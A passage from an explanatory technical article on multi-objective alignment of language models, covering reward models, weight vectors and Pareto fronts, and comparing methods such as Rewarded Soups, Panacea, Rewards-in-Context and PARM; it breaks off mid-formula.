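# Steering one reward model with weight vectors, and who should set the weights

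## Objectives, reward models and weight vectors

Multi-objective alignment is the part of AI alignment that deals with several goals at once. Developers want a language model to be helpful, to avoid causing harm, and perhaps also to be funny or brief, but these qualities conflict. For example, the most complete answer to a question about making explosives is also the most dangerous. An objective is a quality that a response can be scored on, and a set of weights determines how much each objective counts. Usually, developers set the weights before training, which builds a single trade-off into the model. A conditioned model instead takes the weights as an input alongside the user's prompt, so one trained model can serve many trade-offs and the weights can change from one request to the next. A person or an automated system then has to choose the weights.

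### Learning a score from comparisons

The scores come from reward models, which are neural networks that take a prompt and a response and return a number. Developers train them on comparisons, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answers Jacob Zuma, while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The annotator picks the second answer.

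To turn many such choices into a score, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

P(response 1 beats response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 2 from a helpfulness model may not mean the same as a 2 from a harmlessness model.

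The next step in the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to train the language model to write responses that score well. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token (a word or part of a word).

The Bradley-Terry formula uses a single reward function, r, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, amounts to assuming that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. In fact their preferences differ, and even a single annotator will rank the same two answers differently depending on what they are asked to judge. *Safe RLHF* (2023) illustrates this with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The fuller, better organised answer ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness, so a single score per answer cannot reproduce both rankings.

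Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, met the problem early, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected two separate sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other.

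The obvious fix is to train one reward model on both sets, and Bai and colleagues found that this worked fairly well. The resulting assistants helped when appropriate and politely refused harmful requests, and the tension eased as the reward models grew. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 54 reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialists, which were trained on only one kind of data. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Mixing did little harm to ordinary instruction-following (the share was 96% on one such test), but the share fell to about a quarter on several adversarial tests, where a superficially helpful answer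 is the wrong one.

Those figures look worse than they are for two reasons. First, when two specialists rank a pair in opposite ways, one of them must be right, so the standard is higher than any single model could be expected to meet. Second, the models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, whereas Bai and colleagues used models of up to 52 billion parameters. Still, Tanwar and Atanasova looked inside the networks and found a plausible cause. Nearly half of the neurons that matter for helpfulness also matter for harmlessness, and copying their activity from the two specialists into the mixed model pushed it in opposite directions.

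*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which a response's rank depends on the average probability that it beats the alternatives. Its example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of them well-off. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The majority gains slightly and poorer students lose information they badly need, because the comparisons record what people preferred but not how much it mattered to them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) also proves that a single reward cannot align a model with a population of diverse preferences, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*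 (2023) lists the attempt among RLHF's fundamental flaws, which more or better data would not fix.

### Weights, weighted sums and the Pareto front

The alternative is to score each response on every objective separately, then combine the scores at the end using a weight vector. A weight vector is a list of non-negative numbers, one per objective, that add up to 1; many papers call it a preference vector. The set of all such lists is a simplex. With two objectives, the simplex is a line segment from (1, 0), where only the first objective counts, to (0, 1), where only the second does. With three, it is a triangle, and each corner gives one objective all the weight.

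Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results gives the weighted sum, or in technical language the linear scalarization:

weighted sum = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

For example, three responses to one prompt might be scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and harmlessness. Response A is very helpful but rather dangerous, B gives partial help with some care, and C is a flat refusal.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted sum at (0.8, 0.2) |
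|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

B wins when the weights are equal. If w is the weight on helpfulness, A's sum is 0.1 + 0.8w and B's is always 0.6, so A wins once w passes 0.625. By symmetry, C wins once w drops below 0.375. B therefore still wins if w moves from 0.40 to 0.60, but moving w from 0.62 to 0.63 replaces a careful answer with a dangerous one.

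None of the three responses beats another on both objectives. They form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A fourth response scoring (0.5, 0.5) would be off the front, since B scores higher on both. Choosing weights means choosing a point on the front, but Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that no weighted sum can reach the parts of a front that curve inwards.

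The same three responses show what pooling loses. Suppose a share p of the comparisons are about helpfulness, the rest are about harmlessness, and annotators never make mistakes. A beats each rival with probability p, C beats each rival with probability 1 − p, and B's average probability of beating a rival is one half whatever p is. By Borda count, A comes first if p is above one half and C comes first if it is below. B, the compromise that equal weights would choose, never comes out ahead. Real annotators make more mistakes on close calls, so their comparisons carry some information about the size of the gaps, and pooling loses less in practice. But the share of each kind of data still acts as a crude weight.

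### What goes missing when the weights are fixed first

A developer with separate reward models can fix a weight vector, compute the weighted sum and run ordinary RLHF on it, which produces one model for that vector. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers cover the front by repeating the training for one vector after another and keeping all the models, from which a user later picks. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 models, three need 66 and four need 286. Zhou and colleagues found a training method that used a third of the computing resources, but it still produces a separate model for each vector. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) report that training separate models took about ten times the resources of training one conditioned model in their experiments.

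Most developers never train the whole collection. They pick one weight vector and ship one model. People who receive that model cannot tell from its parameters what trade-off was chosen, because the effect is spread over billions of them, and they cannot change the trade-off without retraining. If the developers pooled their data, they may never have set explicit weights. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object that deciding the trade-off before training shifts the responsibility to engineers and makes the outcome less transparent. OpenAI's researchers had already conceded much of this about InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They wrote that they had aligned the model to paid labellers and to themselves, since they wrote the labelling instructions and settled the edge cases, and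 that they did not claim these were the right people to ask.

Rame and colleagues also proposed an early remedy, Rewarded Soups, which trains one specialist per objective from the same starting model and then averages their parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. For weights of (0.7, 0.3), every parameter of the new model is 0.7 times the helpful specialist's value plus 0.3 times the harmless specialist's. Two training runs cover the whole segment, and people can choose the weights after training, when they can see what each mixture does.

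It is a little surprising that this works, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues attribute it to the shared, well-pretrained starting point, from which training moves the specialists only a short way apart; they note that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. In tests with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the averaged models did slightly worse than separately trained ones on one summarisation dataset and slightly better on another. The weakness is that no training run optimises intermediate mixtures such as (0.7, 0.3), so their behaviour is whatever the averaging produces. The method also requires training a full specialist for every objective, which is expensive if the model is large.

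### How a reward reshapes a model's probabilities

Another route leaves the large model alone. It starts from a formula that lies beneath all of RLHF. Developers do not simply maximise reward, because a policy that did so would exploit every flaw in the reward model. They maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, the language model that they started with, and a constant β sets the size of the penalty. That problem has an exact solution:

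π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the base model's probability of writing response y to prompt x, and r is the reward. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. High-reward responses become more likely and low-reward ones less likely, but a response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. With several objectives, r is the weighted sum.

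Suppose the base model writes A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Weights (0.5, 0.5), β = 1 | 48.5% | 32.1% | 19.4% |
| Weights (0.5, 0.5), β = 0.1 | 33.0% | 53.8% | 13.2% |
| Weights (0.8, 0.2), β = 0.1 | 86.9% | 12.9% | 0.3% |

At β = 1 the reward has little effect. At β = 0.1 it puts B first, and changing the weights at that β puts A first instead. Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

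RLHF trains the base model towards this distribution, permanently changing its parameters. The alternative is to keep those parameters frozen and apply the formula while the model writes. However, summing over all possible responses is infeasible, and an ordinary reward model scores only finished responses reliably. An autoregressive reward model avoids both problems by scoring each possible next token. At every step, *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability raised to the power 1/β, then rescales the products to add up to 1. This requires summing only over the vocabulary, which is easy. Only the reward model needs training, and it can be much smaller than the model it steers.

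### Low-rank adapters

Even a small reward model may have billions of parameters, and a weight vector has two or three numbers. Some steerable models simply receive the weights as words in the prompt, as the one that Lee and colleagues trained does. In others, including the reward model of Lin and colleagues, the weights act on low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA after the paper that introduced them. A neural network consists largely of big matrices of parameters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze such a matrix W₀ and add a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

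W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. These matrices A and B are unrelated to the responses above. The rank r is small, often 8 or less. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, a typical square matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 parameters each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 of the original number. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

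The saving is larger still across a whole model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions take up 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, whereas a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. Little seems to be lost in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer*, documentation from an AI company, reports that adapters match full training in this setting even at small ranks, though adapters attached only to a model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, do worse than adapters on all the matrices. Such small corrections are useful for steering because they are more manageable to adjust with two or three numbers.

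### Hypervolume and mean inner product

Researchers judge steerable models mostly by two figures. They generate responses from the model at a range of weight vectors, score the responses on every objective, and average the scores at each vector to get one point per vector.

Hypervolume measures how far out those points lie. With two objectives, it is the area of the region that the points match or beat, down to a chosen reference point; with three, it is a volume. For points A, B and C, with (0, 0) as the reference, the region is 0.9 high up to a helpfulness of 0.1, 0.6 high from there to 0.6, and 0.1 high from 0.6 to 0.9. The area is 0.09 + 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.42. Without B it would be 0.17, so a model that can only go to extremes scores much lower.

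The share of the area lost by removing B depends on the reference point. If that point moves to (−1, −1), the area is 3.22 with B and 2.97 without it, a loss of 8% rather than the earlier 60%. Percentage gains in hypervolume therefore mean little unless the reference point is known, and figures from different test set-ups are not comparable.

Hypervolume also does not depend on which weights produced which point. A model that reversed the weights, giving A to users who ask for harmlessness and C to users who ask for help, would still score 0.42. Mean inner product can detect this error. Researchers compute the weighted sum of the rewards that the model obtained for each requested weight vector, then average the results. If the requests are (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), a model that answers with A, B and C in that order gets 0.74, 0.60 and 0.74, a mean of 0.69. The reversed model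 gets 0.26, 0.60 and 0.26, a mean of 0.37.

Papers tend to present this figure as a measure of how closely the outputs match the requested weights, which is partly true, but it also rises with the size of the rewards. A model that always produced a response scoring (0.8, 0.8), whatever the weights, would get 0.80 and beat the model that follows them. The size of the rewards probably also affected the results of Lin and colleagues. In their tests, the same 7-billion-parameter reward model reached a mean inner product of 2.59 when it guided a base model of the same size and 3.46 when it guided one with 65 billion parameters. The most likely reason for most of the rise is that the larger base model wrote better responses at every setting, but the figure alone cannot separate that from a closer match to the weights.

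## How Panacea builds the weights into a language model's adapters

Rewarded Soups lets people choose the weights after training, but it never trains the mixtures they choose. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a single language model across the whole range of weight vectors. It is meant to serve users as different as children, who need an extremely cautious assistant, and chemists, who already know the hazards and mostly want help. Zhong and colleagues also prove that if labellers weigh the objectives differently and training maximises the average of their rewards, the resulting model follows the average weight vector. If half the labellers use (0.9, 0.1) and half use (0.1, 0.9), training optimises for (0.5, 0.5), which none of them chose.

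Even a rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million parameters. Zhong and colleagues considered producing a separate set for each weight vector, but expected the training to be difficult and unstable. Instead, they kept one adapter and used the weights to set a few numbers inside it.

### An adapter with room for the weights

Those numbers are singular values. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of a column vector u, a row vector vᵀ and a number σ that sets the piece's size. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to do this. It makes the u's perpendicular to one another, and the v's likewise, and the σ's are the singular values. When the matrix acts on an input, each piece outputs u multiplied by σ and by how much the input points along v, so setting σ to zero removes that piece's contribution.

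Where ordinary LoRA learns two thin matrices, SVD-LoRA, which Zhong and colleagues based on an earlier method called AdaLoRA, learns the vectors and the singular values separately. Panacea reserves one piece for each objective and puts the user's weight where its singular value would go:

W = W₀ + (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ) + s(w₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + wₘpₘqₘᵀ)

W₀ is the frozen matrix. The first bracket holds k pieces, which training fits once and all users share. In the second bracket, pᵢ and qᵢ are learned vectors for objective i, wᵢ is the weight on that objective, and s is a learned scale. Zhong and colleagues set k to 8. With two objectives, training then fits 81,929 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix: ten pairs of vectors, eight singular values and the scale. The user supplies the two weights, which are the same for every adapted matrix in the model.

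As a 2-by-2 example of this effect, suppose the helpful piece has p = q = (1, 1)/√2, the harmless piece has p = q = (1, −1)/√2, and s is 0.2. The table omits the shared pieces because they add the same matrix at every setting.

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Sizes of the two pieces | First row of adapter | Second row of adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.20, 0 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.10 |
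| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0 | 0, 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0.20 | 0.10, −0.10 | −0.10, 0.10 |

An input of (1, 1) lies entirely along the helpful direction. For this input, the adapter adds (0.2, 0.2) to the layer's output when the helpfulness weight is 1, (0.16, 0.16) when it is 0.8, and nothing when all the weight is on harmlessness.

The scale s keeps the weights in proportion to the shared singular values. In these experiments the singular values commonly lay between 0.01 and 0.00001, so a raw weight of 0.5 would have swamped them. Their size also differed from one matrix to the next, so each matrix learns its own s. Zhong and colleagues tried fixing s at various values from 1 down to 0.00001, and every one gave a much worse front than the learned scales. Training starts with s at zero, so the weights have no effect at first.

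In the table, the adapter at (0.5, 0.5) is exactly halfway between the adapters at the two extremes. Because the weights sum to 1 and enter the formula linearly, every intermediate Panacea model is a weighted average of the parameters of its corner models, as in Rewarded Soups. Unlike Rewarded Soups, Panacea trains the corner models together, with most of the adapter shared, and tests the averages during training.

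### Training across the range

At each step, the training program draws a weight vector at random, inserts it into all the adapters, runs the resulting model on a batch of prompts and scores the responses on every objective. It then updates the vectors, the shared singular values and the scales to increase

average over w of [w₁J₁(w) + … + wₘJₘ(w)]

where Jᵢ(w) is the average reward on objective i, minus the usual penalty for leaving the base model, for the model that has w in its adapters. The same numbers thus do two jobs. At (0.8, 0.2), the helpful piece is four times as large relative to its full size as the harmless one, and a point of helpfulness also counts four times as much in the update. Zhong and colleagues drew the corners, such as (1, 0), more often than chance would, to make each objective's vectors specialise.

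J can also come from methods other than reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model, and with supervised learning on example answers.

Panacea also tests the Tchebycheff rule in place of the weighted sum. This rule minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score on any objective, and it can reach points on the Pareto front that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose the choice is between response A from the earlier example (0.9 helpful, 0.1 harmless), C (0.1 and 0.9) and a new response D that scores 0.4 on both. Neither A nor C beats D on both objectives, so D is on the Pareto front. But D's weighted sum is 0.4 whatever the weights, while the better of A and C always gets at least 0.5. With an ideal of 1 on each objective and equal weights, the Tchebycheff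 rule picks D, whose worst shortfall is 0.6, against 0.9 for the others. The drawback is that the rule requires an ideal score, which is hard to determine for learned reward models.

### What the proof assumes

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with either rule, Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front for almost every weight vector. This holds for the weighted sum despite the example of D, because the proof lets the model randomise. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats D, so D is not on the front of what policies can achieve. Since any two policies can be blended in this way, the set of achievable averages is convex, and every point on its front maximises some weighted sum.

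One step of the proof needs a small repair because it treats a blend's objective as exactly the average of its parts' objectives, and the penalty for leaving the base model makes this false. But a blend's penalty is no greater than the average of its parts' penalties, so on every objective the blend does at least as well as its parts' average, which is enough for the conclusion. The repair works for reinforcement learning and supervised learning but not for DPO, whose objective lacks the necessary shape.

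The theorem also assumes that a single set of trained parameters can reach the maximum of the weighted objective at every weight vector, and that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses. Zhong and colleagues call these assumptions easy to satisfy, but most of what a sceptic would question is in the first, that one small adapter can serve all trade-offs at once without compromising any of them. The theorem is better read as showing that the training objective has the right target. Experiments can test whether a real training run reaches that target, but they cannot fully settle the question because, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can compute the true front for a language model.

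The randomising argument also matters in practice, because the theorem treats different models as equal if their average scores match. An average of 0.5 on both objectives might come from a model that gives careful partial answers, or from one that gives half its users dangerous instructions and refuses the other half. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to the second case in a different conditioned model, which under some training settings could write helpful or harmless responses but could not balance the two.

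### How well Panacea did

The main experiments used BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and two 7-billion-parameter models from Meta, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2. Zhong and colleagues started from the pretrained versions and gave them only basic instruction training, because publicly available chat models had received so much safety training that they were hard to steer towards answering risky requests. The main comparison was with Rewarded Soups. The table gives the hypervolumes obtained with the weighted sum; only figures in the same row are comparable.

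| Objectives | Model and training | Rewarded Soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | LLaMA 1, RLHF | 517 | 915 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, RLHF | 519 | 840 |
| Helpful, harmless | LLaMA 1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2, RLHF | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| Three chat qualities | Llama 3 8B, supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 |
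| Ten chat qualities | Llama 3 8B, supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The mean inner product rose as well, from 11.26 to 14.27 on LLaMA 1 with RLHF and from 8.59 to 14.68 on Llama 2.

The gains are large with RLHF but slight with DPO. On LLaMA 1, the Tchebycheff version with DPO scored 0.317, below Rewarded Soups. Part of the difference between RLHF and DPO comes from the units. The DPO rows measure how often the model ranks a pair of answers correctly, which leaves less room for a gap. The RLHF rows measure rewards that Zhong and colleagues multiplied by five to match another team's scale, which makes a two-dimensional area 25 times larger.

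The Rewarded Soups baseline is also somewhat doubtful. Zhong and colleagues averaged each of the specialists' three SVD factors separately and then multiplied the averages, instead of averaging the finished matrices. At equal weights, the product has eight terms, six of which combine factors from different specialists. These cross terms do little harm if the specialists' factors stayed similar during training, but they are noise if the factors diverged. This may account for some of Panacea's lead, and it would help explain why multiplying all the weights by a constant made the Rewarded Soups output unreadable while Panacea still gave sensible answers.

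A tougher comparison was with 11 separately trained models, one per weight vector, which researchers usually treat as the upper limit on performance. On LLaMA 1, Panacea's front lay beyond theirs. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one objective helped with the other. The 11 separate runs may also not have reached their best possible results. Zhong and colleagues repeated only one experiment with different random seeds, the RLHF test on Llama 2, where Panacea beat Rewarded Soups all three times.

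The test with ten objectives (humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, formal and so on) shows that the method scales, though in a narrow sense. Llama 3 wrote the training answers after being told to answer in each style. The score measures how well the trained model predicts such answers, so no person judged whether replies at mixed weights were good.

In one sample conversation, a user asks about different ways to steal a car. The model refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness. With 0.75 on harmlessness, it lists kinds of theft, including GPS spoofing and hacking the vehicle's computer. At equal weights it describes bolt cutters and copied keys, and with all the weight on helpfulness it adds more methods and some advice on prevention. The biggest change in behaviour comes between 1 and 0.75 on harmlessness, and a user couldn't predict that from the numbers.

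Zhong and colleagues list as a limitation that they do not know how to find the right weight vector for a given user. They suggest that people try several, since switching takes almost no effort. They also advise deployers to restrict the extremely helpful settings to certain users or occupations. Together, these suggestions imply that the deployer decides which weight vectors are available and the user chooses among them.

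### Mixing parameters or writing in the prompt

Panacea conditions the model on the weights by altering its parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this approach from describing the weights in the prompt.

Conditional Language Policy, published by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues at Google a few months after Panacea, is the more general parameter method. Like Rewarded Soups, it keeps a set of parameters for each objective and mixes them in proportion to the weights, but it trains the sets together on randomly drawn weight vectors. The sets can cover the whole model or only a part of it, such as the attention layers, and share the rest. Gupta and colleagues report that this sharing reduces performance only slightly. They also note that Wang's team got better steering in some cases by putting the weights in the prompt as well. Three of the method's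 developers, including Gupta and Sullivan, later switched to putting the weights only in the prompt. One reason was the cost of serving users, since the system has to mix the parameters again for each request if every request has its own weights. This is less of a problem for Panacea, where a new weight vector only rescales one number per objective in each matrix.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, write target scores into the prompt. They score every answer in a dataset with the reward models, add the scores to the answer's prompt, and train the language model to reproduce the answer by ordinary supervised learning. The model learns what the scores mean by seeing both bad answers with low scores and good answers with high scores. Few answers in the data score well on every objective, so they then prompt the trained model with high target scores to generate more, discard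 those that fall below a threshold on every objective, and train it again.

Users set weights, but this model takes target scores as input, so Yang and colleagues convert the weights into scores. With two objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score in the data as its target. The other objective's target falls linearly to the lowest score as its weight falls to zero. If both rewards run from −2 to 3, weights of (0.8, 0.2) become targets of 3 and 0, and (0.6, 0.4) become 3 and 2. Equal weights set both targets to 3, even if no answer can score 3 on both. On Llama 2 7B, with 160,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method produced a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups and than five separately trained models, and it took about a tenth of the computing time of the five models.

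MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO), the method of Gupta and colleagues, puts the weights at the start of the prompt. The model writes two responses, reward models score both, and the one with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred answer in a DPO update. For responses A and B from the earlier example (B scores 0.6 on both objectives), B is preferred at weights (0.5, 0.5) and A at (0.8, 0.2). The model therefore trains on similar pairs with opposite labels, and only the weights in the prompt explain the difference.

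The method can fail when the model's two responses hardly differ or one is better on both objectives, because the label is then the same at every weight vector and the weights carry no information. Lee and colleagues give this as the reason their own attempt, with LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B, produced fronts that stayed bunched together even after four rounds of training. Gupta and colleagues, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, had found well-spread fronts that beat Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups on both dialogue and summarisation. When another Google model judged the answers, their method's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than those of the alternatives. They still caution that weights in a prompt can guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

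| Method | What is stored | What training changes | What developers must have beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panacea | One adapter, with a piece per objective | Vectors, shared singular values and scales | Reward models or separate data for each objective |
| Conditional Language Policy | A set of parameters per objective, with the rest in common | All the sets together | Reward models |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model | The model, on answers labelled with their scores | Reward models, and each reward's minimum and maximum |
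| MO-ODPO | One model | The model, on pairs of its own responses | Reward models, and bounds that put them on one scale |

Another risk of putting the weights in the prompt is that malicious users could write harmful targets there themselves, as Yang and colleagues warn. Setting the weights in an adapter keeps them out of the conversation, which makes it easier for an operator to limit who can choose which weights.

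### The older methods on newer models

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, compared Panacea with the prompt version of Conditional Language Policy. They retrained both with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm on four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the prompt version had the highest hypervolume of the existing methods, 0.776, and responded most to the weights among the existing conditioned models. But moving the weights from one extreme to the other changed its average helpfulness by only 0.30 and its average harmlessness by 0.38, and in five cases raising an objective's weight lowered the score for that objective. Panacea's scores changed less and moved in the wrong direction more often.

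Their own method, LambdaMix, gives each objective an entire adapter and mixes the adapters by weight. On the same model it had a hypervolume of 0.874, shifted helpfulness by 1.93 and harmlessness by 1.98, and reversed once. Panacea's poor results are therefore hard to blame on parameter conditioning itself. A more likely cause is that the weights control too little of the adapter when each objective has only a single piece in each matrix, at least in models that already have extensive safety training, unlike the ones Zhong and colleagues prepared.

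All of these methods train small adapters and keep the original matrices frozen, but training still has to run the full language model, generate responses with it and pass corrections back through all its layers. Each adapter works only with the model it was trained on. Zhong and colleagues had to train Panacea anew for each version of Llama, and Karouzos and Aletras trained LambdaMix separately for each of their four models. Developers who upgrade the language model have to fine-tune again, and people without access to a model's parameters cannot use these methods.

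## How PARM steers one reward model with a weight vector

Panacea and related methods need retraining for each new language model. Guiding a frozen base model with an autoregressive reward model avoids this. PARM (preference-aware autoregressive reward model) puts the weight vector into that reward model. Lin and colleagues designed it to improve on GenARM, which introduced autoregressive reward models.

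### GenARM, with one reward model per objective

Earlier methods of guiding text generation relied on ordinary reward models, which score only finished responses reliably. ARGS applied these models to unfinished responses. Transfer-Q generated a short continuation for every candidate token and scored that, which is slow. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) reports that generating 128 tokens took 131 seconds with Transfer-Q and 7 seconds with its own method.

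GenARM's reward model is itself a language model. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a response's reward is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

A response whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 thus has a reward of log 0.36, or −1.02.

Training uses the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry formula as an ordinary reward model, but multiplies the gap between two rewards by a constant, β_r, to convert log-probabilities into Bradley-Terry scores. PARM's main experiment sets β_r to 0.01, so a gap of 100 in total log-probability corresponds to a 73% probability that the higher-reward response is preferred. People label only whole responses, but the reward is a sum over tokens, so training has to spread the credit among the tokens. Given two answers about how to deal with people who disagree,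 a harmlessness model trained this way rewarded "respect" and "kind" and marked down "ignore" and "cruel".

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be written as a log-probability without changing its effect. Only the gaps between rewards for the same prompt matter, so one can shift them all until their exponentials sum to 1. The proof covers whole responses, but GenARM chooses one token at a time and rescales the probabilities at each step, so it takes less account of what follows each token. Suppose the first token is X or Y and both models give them equal probability. After X, the base model gives two continuations probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the reward model gives them 10% and 90%. After Y, both models give each of two continuations 50%. At β = 1, the exact formula picks X only 26% of the time, because every continuation of X is unlikely under one of the models. Token-by-token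 guidance picks X half the time. Xu and colleagues argue that, on one theory of how people form preferences, the learned token rewards already reflect what is likely to follow, which would reduce this discrepancy.

GPT-4 compared GenARM's answers to 300 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO, and GenARM won 48% of the comparisons and lost 45%. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 70-billion-parameter base model from the Tulu 2 family. The guided model achieved more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training of the large model had produced, measured by win rates against the smallest Tulu 2 model, and roughly 50 to 60% measured by win rates against GPT-4.

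For several objectives, GenARM trains a reward model for each and multiplies their probabilities, with the weights as exponents:

next-token probability ∝ π_base · π₁^(w₁/β) · π₂^(w₂/β) · …

Lin and colleagues see two problems with using a separate reward model for each of k objectives. All k models have to run for every token, which is slow. The models are also trained independently, so their outputs may conflict when combined, and the text may not match the requested weights.

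Perfectly accurate reward models would lose nothing by being trained separately, because the formula for a weighted sum of rewards prescribes multiplying their probabilities. The complaint about conflict applies to real models, which differ in how extreme their probabilities are. Suppose the next token begins either an answer or a refusal. The helpfulness model gives these probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the harmlessness model gives 0.05 and 0.95. At equal weights and β = 1, their combined effect is the same as that of a single reward model that gives 0.26 and 0.74, because the more extreme probabilities dominate.

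Xu and colleagues adjusted for such differences by hand. They trained the helpfulness model with β_r at 0.5 and the harmlessness model with β_r at 0.01, and they let the harmlessness coefficient go up to 5 but capped the helpfulness coefficient at 1. With these settings, GenARM produced a better front than Rewarded Soups and did about as well as models trained separately for each trade-off. But each new objective would probably need similar tuning.

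### How two weights set an adapter

PARM has one reward model, whose parameters depend on the weight vector. As in Panacea, the weights set only a few numbers inside an adapter. Lin and colleagues' version, preference-aware bilinear low-rank adaptation (PBLoRA), puts a small square matrix between LoRA's two thin ones and has the weights set only that:

θ(α) = θ₀ + s B W(α) A

In PARM's notation, α is the weight vector, θ₀ is the frozen matrix and s is a scale factor. For rank r, A has r rows, B has r columns and W is r by r. A takes r measurements of the input, W mixes them, and B turns each of the r results into an output direction. Ordinary LoRA has no mixing step, so each of A's measurements affects only the corresponding direction in B.

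Different objectives have much in common, since both a helpful answer and a harmless one should be fluent and on topic. PBLoRA therefore divides the adapter into a part that all weight vectors share and a part that depends on the weights:

B W(α) A = B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(α)A₂

Training fits W₁ once. W₂ comes from a linear layer, which multiplies the weights by learned numbers and adds the results. With two objectives, this amounts to

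W₂(α) = α₁M₁ + α₂M₂

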